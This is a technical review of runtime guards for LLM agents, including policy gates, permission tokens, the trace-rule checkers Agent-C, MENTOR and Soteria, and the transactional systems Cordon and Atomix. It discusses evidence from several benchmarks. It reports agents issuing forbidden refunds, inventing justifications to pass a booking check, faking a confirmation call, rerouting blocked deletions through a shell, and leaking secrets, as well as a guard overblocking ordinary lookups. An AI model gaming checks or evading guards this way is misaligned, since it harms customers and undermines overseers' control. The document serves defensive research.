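*Reason Less, Verify More* tested call-level gates in another domain, with an airline agent on GPT-4o-mini. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke policy, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. Adding four gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test.

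The airline gates probably raised success because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so preventing it can keep the task from failing. In the banking test, a write made before verification could leave the database in the same state as one made afterwards, so refusing the early write made the agent comply with the rule but didn't correct the outcome.

Almost all of the airline gain came from a single gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was correct every time, while another gate was correct only 5% of the time. In a retail domain, where the tools already rejected forbidden requests, the gates added little. A developer who controls the tool can therefore often put the precondition inside it instead of adding a separate gate.

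*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports weaker results for a gate that combines code with a model's judgement of the conversation. On airline tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for two. Telecom results improved for all eight models tested, but there the system also stopped agents from giving up too early, which may account for much of the gain.

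Both systems sometimes let a call through without a valid check. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* allow the call if the gate's own code crashes. The gate in *Think Before You Act* can send a write call back twice, and then lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. Allowing these calls prevents a faulty gate from stopping the agent's work, and may be reasonable for a seat change. A gate on deleting customer accounts should block the call in both cases.

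### Hiding a tool until its condition holds

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* describes a design with features of both kinds of gate. The prompt always contains a short summary of every tool, but the model receives the full description of a tool, including its arguments, only when the tool passes two tests:

```
active = similarity(request, tool) >= 0.28 and preconditions_hold(tool, state)
```

The similarity score measures how closely the tool's summary matches the user's request in meaning. The preconditions check the state of the run, such as whether an earlier search returned a result. At most ten tools become active in a turn. The others are hidden from the model, and if it calls one anyway, the runtime rejects the call and lists the available tools.

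The similarity test can interfere with the preconditions. If a user asks the agent to delete inactive accounts, the deletion tool will match the request well, but a backup tool with the summary "copy records to storage" may not. The agent would then be unable to make the backup that deletion requires, so it could not delete the accounts. A developer could avoid this by activating any tool that can satisfy another tool's precondition.

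Like a stage gate, the preconditions can't check the contents of a call, because they run before the model writes it. They can confirm that a backup exists, but not that it covers the accounts the agent is about to delete.

The design is mainly meant to save text. On a simulated set of 120 tools, the paper reports that tool descriptions fell by 95%, from 47,312 tokens per turn to 2,368. The second number can't include the summaries, which the paper estimates at about 4,800 tokens. With them, the total would be roughly 7,200, still a saving of about 85%.

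The paper projects its safety and success figures without having run live agents on the tasks. It estimates that task success would rise from 72% to 94%, and that the success rate of attacks through malicious tool descriptions would fall from 38% to 6%.

### Permission from four sources

A precondition such as a finished backup doesn't settle whether this agent should be deleting accounts at all. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) divides that decision into four variables, each with a different owner.

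| Variable | Who sets it | What it decides for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operator's policy | Whether the agent may use the deletion tool at all |
| Intent | The person or program that starts the task | The highest level of action allowed in this task |
| Impact | The tool's author | The level of this call: 0 for a read, 1 for a write, 2 for a deletion |
| Clearance | An outside service | Whether this user may delete these accounts |

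The runtime checks that the tool is in scope, then that the call's impact doesn't exceed the intent or any lower cap on that tool. Finally, it queries the clearance service and refuses the call if the service doesn't respond. A nightly job might start with intent 0, so it could find the inactive accounts but not back them up. A human operator normally starts a task with intent 1, which allows the backup. The deletion requires an explicit override to intent 2.

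The model can't set any of the gate's four variables, so a planted instruction can't raise the agent's permissions. Guerin and Guerin claim that compromising one variable doesn't compromise the whole gate, but that is true only if another variable would have stopped the call. If a developer mistakenly labels a deletion tool as a read, and the tool is in scope and has clearance, the nightly job can delete accounts.

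Scope, intent and impact don't record what has happened in the run. They can show that an operator is allowed to delete accounts, but not that a backup exists. A developer would have to add the backup check to the clearance service, which receives the tool's name, the arguments and the user's identity, and could query the backup system.

When KAIJU refuses a call, it reports to the model only that the step failed. Guerin and Guerin withhold the reason so that an attacker who controls the model can't use refusals to work out the policy. But an honest agent that forgot the backup then isn't told that this was the reason. KAIJU also responds to failed steps by trying other arguments or another tool. A refused deletion could therefore lead the agent to attempt the same deletion through a shell, where KAIJU judges a command's impact by matching patterns in its text. Rashidi's test of command lists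 showed that such matching can be fragile.

Guerin and Guerin measured how quickly the system worked and how many tasks it finished. They didn't test whether an attacker could get a forbidden call past the gate.

### Permission that expires

A runtime can also record a permission in a token with a narrow scope and an expiry time. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this with agents that could delete files. It works like this:

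1. Before calling the model, the runtime issues a token for one kind of action in one place, such as deleting files in a temporary folder. The token carries a code computed with a secret key, so nobody without the key can alter it unnoticed.
2. The model proposes a deletion. It never receives the token.
3. The runtime reads the file path in the call, follows any links to the real location, and checks that a valid token covers it.
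4. If the token is missing, has expired or covers a different folder, the runtime refuses the call and tells the model.

Leong favours checking outside the model because the model's behaviour can change without notice. Under the same instructions, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 1 of 126 on another.

The sandbox test ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no file outside a token's scope was deleted. Only 600 of the trials involved a model, because the other 750 tested forged or expired messages, which the runtime rejected before calling one. In those 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the runtime refused every attempt. As in the banking test, the result mostly confirms that the code does what its author wrote it to do.

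In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path led through a link inside the permitted folder that pointed outside it. A simpler check that only compared the text of the path with the name of the folder would have allowed all 34.

A token can't show whether anyone wants the deletion. When a planted message asked the agent to delete files inside the permitted folder, it did so in 31 of 42 trials. For the customer accounts, the runtime could issue a token for forty account numbers, valid for ten minutes, once the backup system confirmed it held all forty. The agent then couldn't delete a forty-first account or use the same permission next week, but the token wouldn't protect a paying customer whom a faulty search had put on the list.

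These results come from an October 2026 revision. In it, Leong withdrew several claims from the August version about how well models recognise forged instructions, and limited the claims about enforcement to what had been tested in the sandbox. Leong hasn't released the code, and the trials didn't test what happens if the files change between the check and the deletion.

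## Rules about the order of actions

A shop's policy requires its customer service agent to confirm who a customer is before reading any order. The call that reads an order contains only an order number, so a gate that inspects the call alone can't check whether the agent has complied. Whether the call is allowed depends on the trace, which shows if the agent confirmed the customer's identity earlier in the conversation.

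A developer can sometimes handle such a condition by recording one fact. The gate in the banking experiment, for example, recorded that an identity check had succeeded. This approach gets awkward when a rule mentions particular objects. If the agent may delete an account only after backing up that same account, the runtime needs a separate record for each account and code that compares the right ones. Several research systems instead let the developer write a rule about the trace, and a program keeps and compares the records.

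### Contracts, and what a monitor can enforce

The idea of attaching conditions to a step of a program goes back to Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A precondition must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition will hold afterwards if the precondition held and the step finishes. One step's postcondition can be the next step's precondition. For example, if the backup's postcondition is that every account on the list is in the backup, this meets the deletion's precondition.

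Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program run and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties. These are policies whose violations happen at a definite moment and can't be repaired later. "Never delete an account before backing it up" is a safety property, but "Notify every customer whose account you delete" isn't, because at any point in the run the program might still send the notice later.

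An agent's runtime can do slightly more than Schneider's monitor. It can block the agent from finishing while notices are outstanding, and it can show the model which ones are missing. But it can't make the model send them, and if it never lifts the block, the agent never stops running.

### How Agent-C checks a proposed call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a runtime that checks each proposed call against written rules about the trace. The developer can require that one call come before or after another, that a sequence of calls occur, or that a condition hold for every call to a tool or for at least one. Slightly tidied up, their rule for reading an order looks like this:

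```
before(
    get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
    f: find_user_id_by_email(email = anything),
    output(f) is not an error
    and owner(o) == output(f)
    and order_exists(o)
)
```

1. The first line names the call that the rule restricts. The letter `o` stands for whatever order number the model supplies.
2. `True` means that the rule always applies. A developer could put a condition here instead, for example to cover only some orders.
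3. The next line names the call that must have come earlier, a search for the customer by email. The letter `f` labels that call so that the rule can refer to its result.
4. The last three lines require that the search found a customer, that this customer owns the order, and that the order exists.

Without the ownership line, a customer could prove her own identity and then read someone else's order. In one test, an agent guarded by the rule system AgentSpec authenticated Sophia Hernandez and then tried to read one of Ethan Thomas's orders. Neither the call nor the trace contained the owner's name, so Agent-C gets it from the shop's database through a read-only function that the tool's developer must provide.

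Agent-C translates the rule into a statement of first-order logic, with `t` and `s` standing for steps in the trace:

```
for every step t:
    if tool(t) = get_order_details
    then there is a step s < t such that
        tool(s) = find_user_id_by_email
        and result(s) is not an error
        and owner(order(t)) = result(s)
        and order_exists(order(t))
```

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements all true. Z3 checks whether the run could continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If a rule requires the agent to find the customer before reading an order, and the agent tries to read the order first, no later call can fix the violation, so Agent-C discards the call. When a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent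 can still satisfy it until the run ends. If the agent stops with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error. It detects this violation but doesn't prevent it, as Schneider's result would suggest.

A call passes only if the Z3 solver finds a continuation. Kamath and colleagues set a two-minute limit on the search, and in their algorithm a timeout blocks the call.

After discarding a call, Agent-C tries to get a better one. With an open model, it controls text generation, so it can go back to the point where the model chose a tool and sample again with a penalty on the rejected choice. Providers of closed models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation for the model to read on its next turn.

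The finer method also helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complete more retail tasks: 42.1%, compared with 36.5% under repeated prompting. The model broke no rules with either method. For Claude, the error message may matter more than the resampling, because Kamath and colleagues ran it at temperature 0, where the same prompt tends to produce the same call.

### Results on τ-bench

The tests of Agent-C used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each domain, the tests also included 17 new tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks it completed without breaking a rule.

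Across all tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. In the paper's headline figures, utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The results for ordinary customers in each domain were as follows.

| Model and domain | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
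| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, these utility figures are about 66% and 69% for Claude and 61% and 64% for GPT-5. They are several points below the headline figures, but the gains are similar.

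The overall conformance figures also combine results for ordinary and hostile customers. Claude broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail tasks, but in 13 of the 17 tasks with a hostile customer. It carried out the forbidden request in five of those 13. In one task, a customer demanded a PayPal refund for a credit card order, and Claude tried to issue it although its prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, no model completed a forbidden request.

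The rise in utility is weaker evidence than it looks, because utility can rise even if the agent gets no more work done. A task that an unguarded agent finishes while breaking a rule counts as a failure, so preventing the violation can turn it into a success.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard, on open Qwen3 models. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (such as a call to the refund tool), a condition, and a response (such as refusing the call). DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a policy written in plain English rather than as formal rules. These are the results for Qwen3-32B with ordinary customers.

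| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard made the agent more compliant in retail but much less useful, partly because it refused so many calls. AgentSpec did better on both compliance and usefulness, and it completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C. The same researchers wrote the rules for AgentSpec and Agent-C, and they argue that AgentSpec can't express conditions about the state behind a tool, such as who owns an order. They left DynaGuard and AgentSpec out of the tests on Claude and GPT-5 because neither can guarantee conformance. That is a poor reason to skip the comparison, since a guard without a guarantee might still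 have stopped nearly every violation on a stronger model.

### Telling a blocked agent what to do next

In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row from an agent running on the open model Gemma 4. It required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, even to look up flights, although the manual required confirmation only for changes to the database. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it ran out of steps.

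Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe this kind of stalling as the most common failure of other guards in their tests. Their system, also called MENTOR, gives a blocked agent a specific call that would be allowed. It works like this:

1. Before deployment, language models translate the company's manual into rules. Some concern the order of calls and others the permitted arguments.
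2. A program compiles the rules on order into a graph. Each point in the graph records what the rules still require. The graph marks calls that would break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that bring the task closer to completion.
3. During the run, a small model turns the user's request and any free-text results into fixed labels, such as "500 km or more".
4. Before each call, MENTOR checks the graph and uses Z3 to check the arguments. If it blocks the call, it quotes the rule to the agent and suggests either the missing step or the same call with corrected arguments.

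Suppose a manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason when economy is full. An employee asks for a business-class ticket from Toronto to Chicago. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the check. If the agent later tries to book business class, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.

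AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of a similar task. It didn't give the agent an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

Without any guard, agents often made up an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected business class and explained that it required one. This shows a danger in explaining refusals, and KAIJU withholds reasons because of a similar danger. MENTOR largely avoids the problem because it reads the reason from the user's original request, so a reason invented in the tool call can't unlock the booking.

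Explaining a refusal to an agent is safe when the agent can satisfy the condition only by doing the required work. For example, telling it to back up the accounts first is useful if the backup system keeps the record. An explanation is risky if the agent can fake the condition, such as by writing a missing manager's approval itself.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs completed it and followed the manual. On the four domains of the MANTRA benchmark, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 14 to 27 percentage points, for example from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 3 to 14 points. Each domain has only about 45 to 55 tasks, so the smallest gains could be noise.

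On MANTRA's IT operations tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% unguarded, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The researchers wrote AgentSpec's rules using MENTOR's translation process, so better translation probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap between AgentSpec and MENTOR. The gap is also uncertain, because the standard errors are about seven points. The researchers didn't test Agent-C because they understood that its code wasn't available.

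Some agents can't follow text suggestions. On MANTRA, the suggestions sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1, a small and fairly old model. For such cases, MENTOR can also change the model's output probabilities as it writes a tool call, ruling out forbidden tools and favouring useful ones. This raised Llama's scores from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. The developer needs access to these probabilities and has to adapt the method to each model's tool-call format.

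MENTOR also tracks duties, such as archiving a scan report after installing software, and blocks the agent from finishing until they are done. On MANTRA, it lifts this block after 25 tool calls, because an agent that can't complete a duty would otherwise run forever. So MENTOR firmly guarantees "before" rules, but an agent can eventually finish without satisfying an "after" rule.

### Verifying the plan as well

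Advice given when a call is refused can come too late if an earlier call has already left the agent with no good way to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan before any tool runs and then checks each call.

In their system, Soteria, a model writes the plan as a small program. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results decide which step comes next. Every tool has a contract in Hoare's sense, and separate rules govern the trace. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove three things:

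- Every call meets its tool's precondition, given the conditions and results that led to it.
- The plan can't reach a step from which there is no way forward.
- Every path through the plan satisfies every rule about the trace.

In one example, an airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. Dafny finds that the plan can cancel without checking whether any flights have been flown. The planner receives this error and tries again, up to eight times. A check at the tool call would also have stopped the cancellation, but only once the agent reached that step.

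The proof assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. Soteria checks the result of each call against the tool's postcondition and aborts if the result doesn't meet it, but by then the call has already taken effect. Plans can't contain open-ended loops, so a planner can't write "try the backup again until it works" as a single repeated step.

Another model carries out the plan. By default, it may depart from the plan as long as a monitor finds that each call complies with the rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can consult the remaining steps of the plan. Developers can instead choose a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan. When no plan passes all the checks, Soteria uses the one that came closest and relies on the monitor to block calls that break the rules.

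He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four models. It had no violations in any combination of benchmark and model, and its success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and a terminal.

| Benchmark | Finished, no guard | Finished without a violation, no guard | Finished without a violation, AgentSpec | Finished without a violation, Soteria |
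|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The airline and retail gains are too large to come only from preventing violations. Opus finished 53.5% of retail tasks without a guard, even when violations didn't count against it, and 90.4% with Soteria. Much of the difference probably comes from the plans, which Soteria's planner builds from a library of verified procedures for jobs such as cancellations and refunds. The other systems received the same policy but not this library.

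Verifying the plan alone did little for compliance. He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, conformance was 74% with an unverified plan, 80% with a verified plan, and 80% with the library as well. It reached 100% only when they added the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 54%, 56%, 58% and 100%. An agent that is free to leave its plan will sometimes do so, and a proof about the plan then doesn't cover what the agent does. They didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it isn't clear how much of the final success rate depends on having both.

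He et al. conclude that safety and utility "need not be traded off", but their Toolathlon results don't fully support this. Opus finished 30.2% of those tasks unguarded and 18.6% with Soteria. One of the rules requires the agent to read every file back after writing it. Whether a user prefers Soteria despite the lower completion rate will depend on whether they care about that rule or only want the documents edited.

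### What 100% conformance leaves out

Agent-C and Soteria refuse any call that would break a written rule. Their 100% results, like the zero counts in the banking and sandbox tests, therefore mostly confirm that the code works. The protection such a system gives depends on whether its rules express what the company wanted.

For Agent-C, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's policies. For MENTOR, one instance of Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, another invented sample runs and labelled them as compliant or not, and a third settled disagreements. The process ends when the rules and the labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement is some evidence that the rules are right, but two instances of the same model may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Weaker models produced worse rules, and compliance fell. Anand and colleagues also cite studies in which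 human experts found it difficult to translate policies into rules.

A model drafted Soteria's rules. The researchers then corrected the draft by going through the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. They also fixed wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve rules, but the 100% therefore applies to rules revised after the researchers had seen how the agents behaved. A company deploying such a system for the first time would have rules that had not yet been revised in this way.

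Some direct evidence on how well models translate policies comes from Kamath and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules. Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with these rules as with the handwritten ones. But they tested this only with ordinary customers, and one of Claude's rules, as printed in the paper, appears to have a serious hole. The human version allows the agent to read a customer's details only if it has authenticated that customer. Claude's version requires only that the agent has successfully looked up some customer by email, so a customer could identify herself and then ask for someone else's address. Ordinary customers don't do that, so the test couldn't reveal the problem.

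Claude's rule is weaker than the human one, although its six extra conditions make it look stricter. Kamath and colleagues describe these conditions as additional checks that other rules cover. Each requires the agent to look up the customer's details before using a particular tool, such as the one for exchanges. They barely restrict the agent, because Claude joined them with "or" and only one has to hold. A "before" condition holds automatically if the agent never uses the tool it restricts, so an agent that makes no exchanges satisfies the whole group, even if it cancels an order without looking anything up.

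The model-written AgentSpec rules in the *NOMOS* figures had the same weakness, missing far more dangerous cases than they raised false alarms.

A rule can also translate a policy faithfully and still rely on poor evidence. The shop's policy requires the agent to get a customer's confirmation before cancelling an order. A conversation isn't a tool call, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer agreed. Their rule for cancellations requires an earlier call to this tool with the right order number, but it doesn't check that the customer said yes. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by calling `action_confirmed` without asking anyone. Resampling may even encourage this, because it pushes the model towards whatever call will satisfy the rule.

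None of the three systems controls the agent's messages to the user either, so an agent could follow every rule about reading a customer's order and then give the customer a false delivery date. Anand and colleagues consider MENTOR unsuitable for work that involves talking to people.

A rule that is too strict is easier to find, because work stops. If two rules contradict each other outright, Z3 can find no acceptable continuation and Agent-C blocks every call. A rule that is too loose gives no such signal. Suppose a developer writes this one for the deletion task:

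```
before(
    delete_in_production(accounts = a), True,
    b: back_up(accounts = anything),
    output(b) == "ok"
)
```

The agent backs up one account and then deletes forty. Z3 confirms that a successful backup came before the deletion, and the log records full conformance. The rule needs another line requiring the backup to cover every account in `a`. Even then, it would accept a backup that has since gone out of date, which is a separate problem from the order of the calls.

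Benchmark designers make the same mistake. Anand and colleagues found that the evaluator of SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, accepts some incorrect runs because it checks which tools an agent called but not the arguments. They left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

Hostile tests help only if they go beyond the rules. Kamath and colleagues based their 34 hostile tasks on the same policies as the rules, and counted harm only when the agent made calls from a list they had written in advance. To find a loose rule, someone, preferably not the person who wrote it, has to write runs that a correct rule would block, such as backing up one account and deleting another, and confirm that the gate stops them.

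## Holding effects back until the whole task can be checked

An agent investigating an outage reads the application's logs, summarises the errors, and posts the summary to the on-call team's Slack channel. Any sensible policy would allow all three calls. But the logs contain an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another), and the model copies it into the summary, so everyone in the channel has it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a runtime should hold back an agent's effects until it can check the task as a whole.

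### Why a check on each call misses the leak

A gate on the Slack call receives the channel name and the message text. A scanner may find the key if it appears verbatim in the text, but probably won't if the model has encoded it or split it over two messages.

Chen, Dong and colleagues state the problem formally. Let `H` be the full history of a run and `view(H)` the part of it that a gate can inspect. If a harmful history and a harmless one give the same view, the gate has to treat them alike. For example, two agents might post the same sentence about a failing server, where one took it from a public status page and the other from a confidential log. A gate that inspects only the message must allow both or block both.

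A rule about the trace can use more information, but "never post to Slack after reading a log" would block every outage report. The gate needs a record of which results went into the message. CaMeL keeps such a record for the values in its program, so these records aren't unique to systems that hold effects back.

The problem extends beyond leaks. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites experiments in which chains of individually harmless calls produced a harmful result in over 90% of attacks. One response is to predict whether a run will end in harm. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of a guard that simulates possible next actions and judges them. The guard added about 6.7 seconds to each step, while the agent itself needed 3.9 seconds.

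When effects are held back, the runtime can check what the agent actually did instead of predicting what it will do. It can also discard earlier changes when a later step goes wrong.

### Three ideas from databases

Database engineers have long had to make several changes take effect together or not at all. Their standard method for changes spread over several databases is two-phase commit. Suppose a program moves money from an account in one database to an account in another:

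1. A coordinator asks both databases to prepare. Each one saves its change in a form that survives a crash, and answers yes or no.
2. If both answer yes, the coordinator tells them to commit. If either answers no, it tells them to discard the change.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that engineers have extended this method from databases to message queues and other services. But every participant has to support the protocol, and most of the services that agents use don't. An ordinary email server, for example, can't guarantee that it will send a message later and then hold it until it receives a signal to proceed.

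Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser method, the saga, in 1987. Each step of a saga takes effect immediately and has a compensating action. If a program books a flight and then can't find a hotel, it cancels the flight. Other people don't have to wait for the whole task to finish, but they can see and act on the half-finished work. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensating action is a new operation that needs its own permissions and can fail.

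The third idea comes from programs that recover from a crash by returning to a saved state. Such a program can't take back anything it has already sent, so it delays each output until it has saved enough state that it will never need to return to a point before that output. For example, a cash machine should record a withdrawal before it hands over the notes. Business software often delays its output with an outbox. The program saves an order and adds its confirmation email to the outbox in the same database transaction, and a second program sends the email afterwards. If the order fails, the outbox contains no email to send.

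Few agent systems use any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

### Cordon's three phases

Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction, in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but the runtime redirects its effects. Changes to files go to a shadow copy, which the agent's later reads also use, so the agent finds its own edits while nobody else does. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox.
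2. **Validate.** The runtime checks the changes, the outbox, the agent's permissions and the origin of each result together. It may ask a person to approve a particular action.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the checks pass, the runtime copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

During the first phase, Cordon gives every result an identifier. When the agent uses one result to produce another, Cordon records the link. In the outage example, these links connect the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. One of Cordon's rules forbids any chain of links from a secret to an unauthorised destination, so Cordon can block the message without finding the key in its text.

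This rule also treats a careful summary that leaves out the key the same way as the leak, because both come from the log. Nearly every useful outage report also draws on the log. If the company authorises the channel for material from the logs, the rule lets the leak through. Otherwise, somebody has to approve each report.

The shadow copy helps with calls whose effects nobody can predict from the arguments. In one of Cordon's tests, an agent called a routine-looking helper command that added a line to a configuration file for SSH, the program used to log in to remote machines. Cordon ran the command on a copy of the working folder, compared the files before and after, and found the change. In another test, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted far more files than the policy allowed.

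Cordon can't protect against effects that it doesn't intercept. Its shadow copy covers files and supported settings, but not changes that a plugin makes to a remote database without going through Cordon. Cordon either rejects such a tool or records that the effect is outside its control. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) similarly notes that the protection provided by Cordon and Atomix, a related system, depends on assumptions about how each tool behaves.

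### The 45 risky workflows

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that end in a forbidden effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| System | Stopped before commit | Detected afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters based on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers built these workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk that become apparent only across a task. Cordon's rules cover the same kinds of risk, so a perfect score was likely. As the paper describes the test, the 14 is a total across the nine kinds of defence, each of which was tested only on its own five workflows, using an adapter that the researchers had written. They didn't report how many of the 45 a combination of defences would have stopped, although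 companies commonly use more than one.

All 45 workflows were also harmful, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 45 as well. Cordon clearly doesn't block everything, because the agent could still complete ordinary tasks with it. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, which would fit a difference of one task out of 40. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both scores were 100%. But neither test looks large or hard enough to reveal a modest number of false blocks. A better test would pair each risky workflow with a harmless version, such as an outage report that leaves out the key.

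### How a safeguard could save time

The paper reports that Cordon cut the average task time by 24.6% to 27.9%, not counting time spent waiting for approvals. It's odd for a system that copies folders and checks every effect to be faster than one that does neither.

Cordon saves time by cutting work short. The researchers measured this saving on the same 45 workflows, all of which gave Cordon something to stop. In the fastest cases, it ended the run before the agent had built and sent a long command to upload a secret. Total model calls fell from 162 to between 119 and 127, and waiting for the model takes up most of the time in any run.

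Ordinary tasks get no such saving because there is nothing to stop. Cordon's own work took 22% to 23% of the remaining time, or roughly four seconds per task. The same overhead would make an ordinary task of the same length take about 16% longer. This is a rough estimate because the paper gives no times for the ordinary benchmarks.

Approvals change the picture again.

| Mode | Average task time, approvals included | Change |
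|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | |
| Every request approved | 31.35 s | 22.7% slower |
| Risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | 7.5% faster |
| Some approved, some rejected | 31.12 s | 21.8% slower |

By subtraction, the wait in the second row averaged about 12 seconds per task. A person in a meeting will take longer.

The researchers measured rollback separately by running five scripted failures three times each. They compared Cordon with Git, the version-control program most developers would use to undo an agent's edits.

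| Method | Median rollback time | Typical number of leftover changes | Work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The last two columns matter more than the timings. Git's ordinary commands left new untracked files behind, and even the thorough version failed to restore file permissions. Cordon was slower overall, taking 179 milliseconds for the failed step, rollback and resumption together, compared with 100 to 111 for Git, because Cordon does its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong.

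### Several agents on the same order

Suppose one agent is cancelling a customer's order while another changes its delivery address. Both read the order, plan, and then write. If each agent locks the order only while one of its calls is running, the second can write an address to an order the first has just cancelled. A lock on the whole workflow prevents this, but it can make agents wait even when they are working on different orders.

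Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, deal with this by numbering transactions and keeping a marker, called a frontier, for each resource. The program that coordinates the agents moves an order's frontier forward when it knows that no earlier work on that order can still arrive. Atomix then applies this rule:

```
commit(T) only if, for every resource r that T read or may change:
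    frontier(r) >= number(T)
```

If the cancellation is number 7 and the address change is number 8, the address change waits until the cancellation has finished. The second agent's copy of the order is then out of date, so Atomix aborts the address change, and the agent can try again with the current order. An agent working on a different order doesn't wait for either.

In a simulation with four agents competing for the same order, unprotected agents committed about five conflicting changes per run. Locking single calls made almost no difference. Atomix and locking the whole workflow both reduced the conflicts to zero, but with workflow locking each agent waited 112 milliseconds on average, and the wait grew when the researchers put a real model call between reading and writing.

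Atomix also treats effects differently according to whether the runtime can delay or undo them. It holds local file changes and irreversible actions, such as emails, until commit. It runs reversible external actions immediately and compensates for them after an abort. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that were going to abort, so any email the agent sent was a mistake.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
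|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

In a matching test where the emails should go out, every method delivered all 500. The zero follows from the design, and two older methods also scored zero when the researchers set them up for the email tool. The last row is more informative. Atomix held the email because a developer had correctly classified it as irreversible, a classification the Model Context Protocol's labels can't express.

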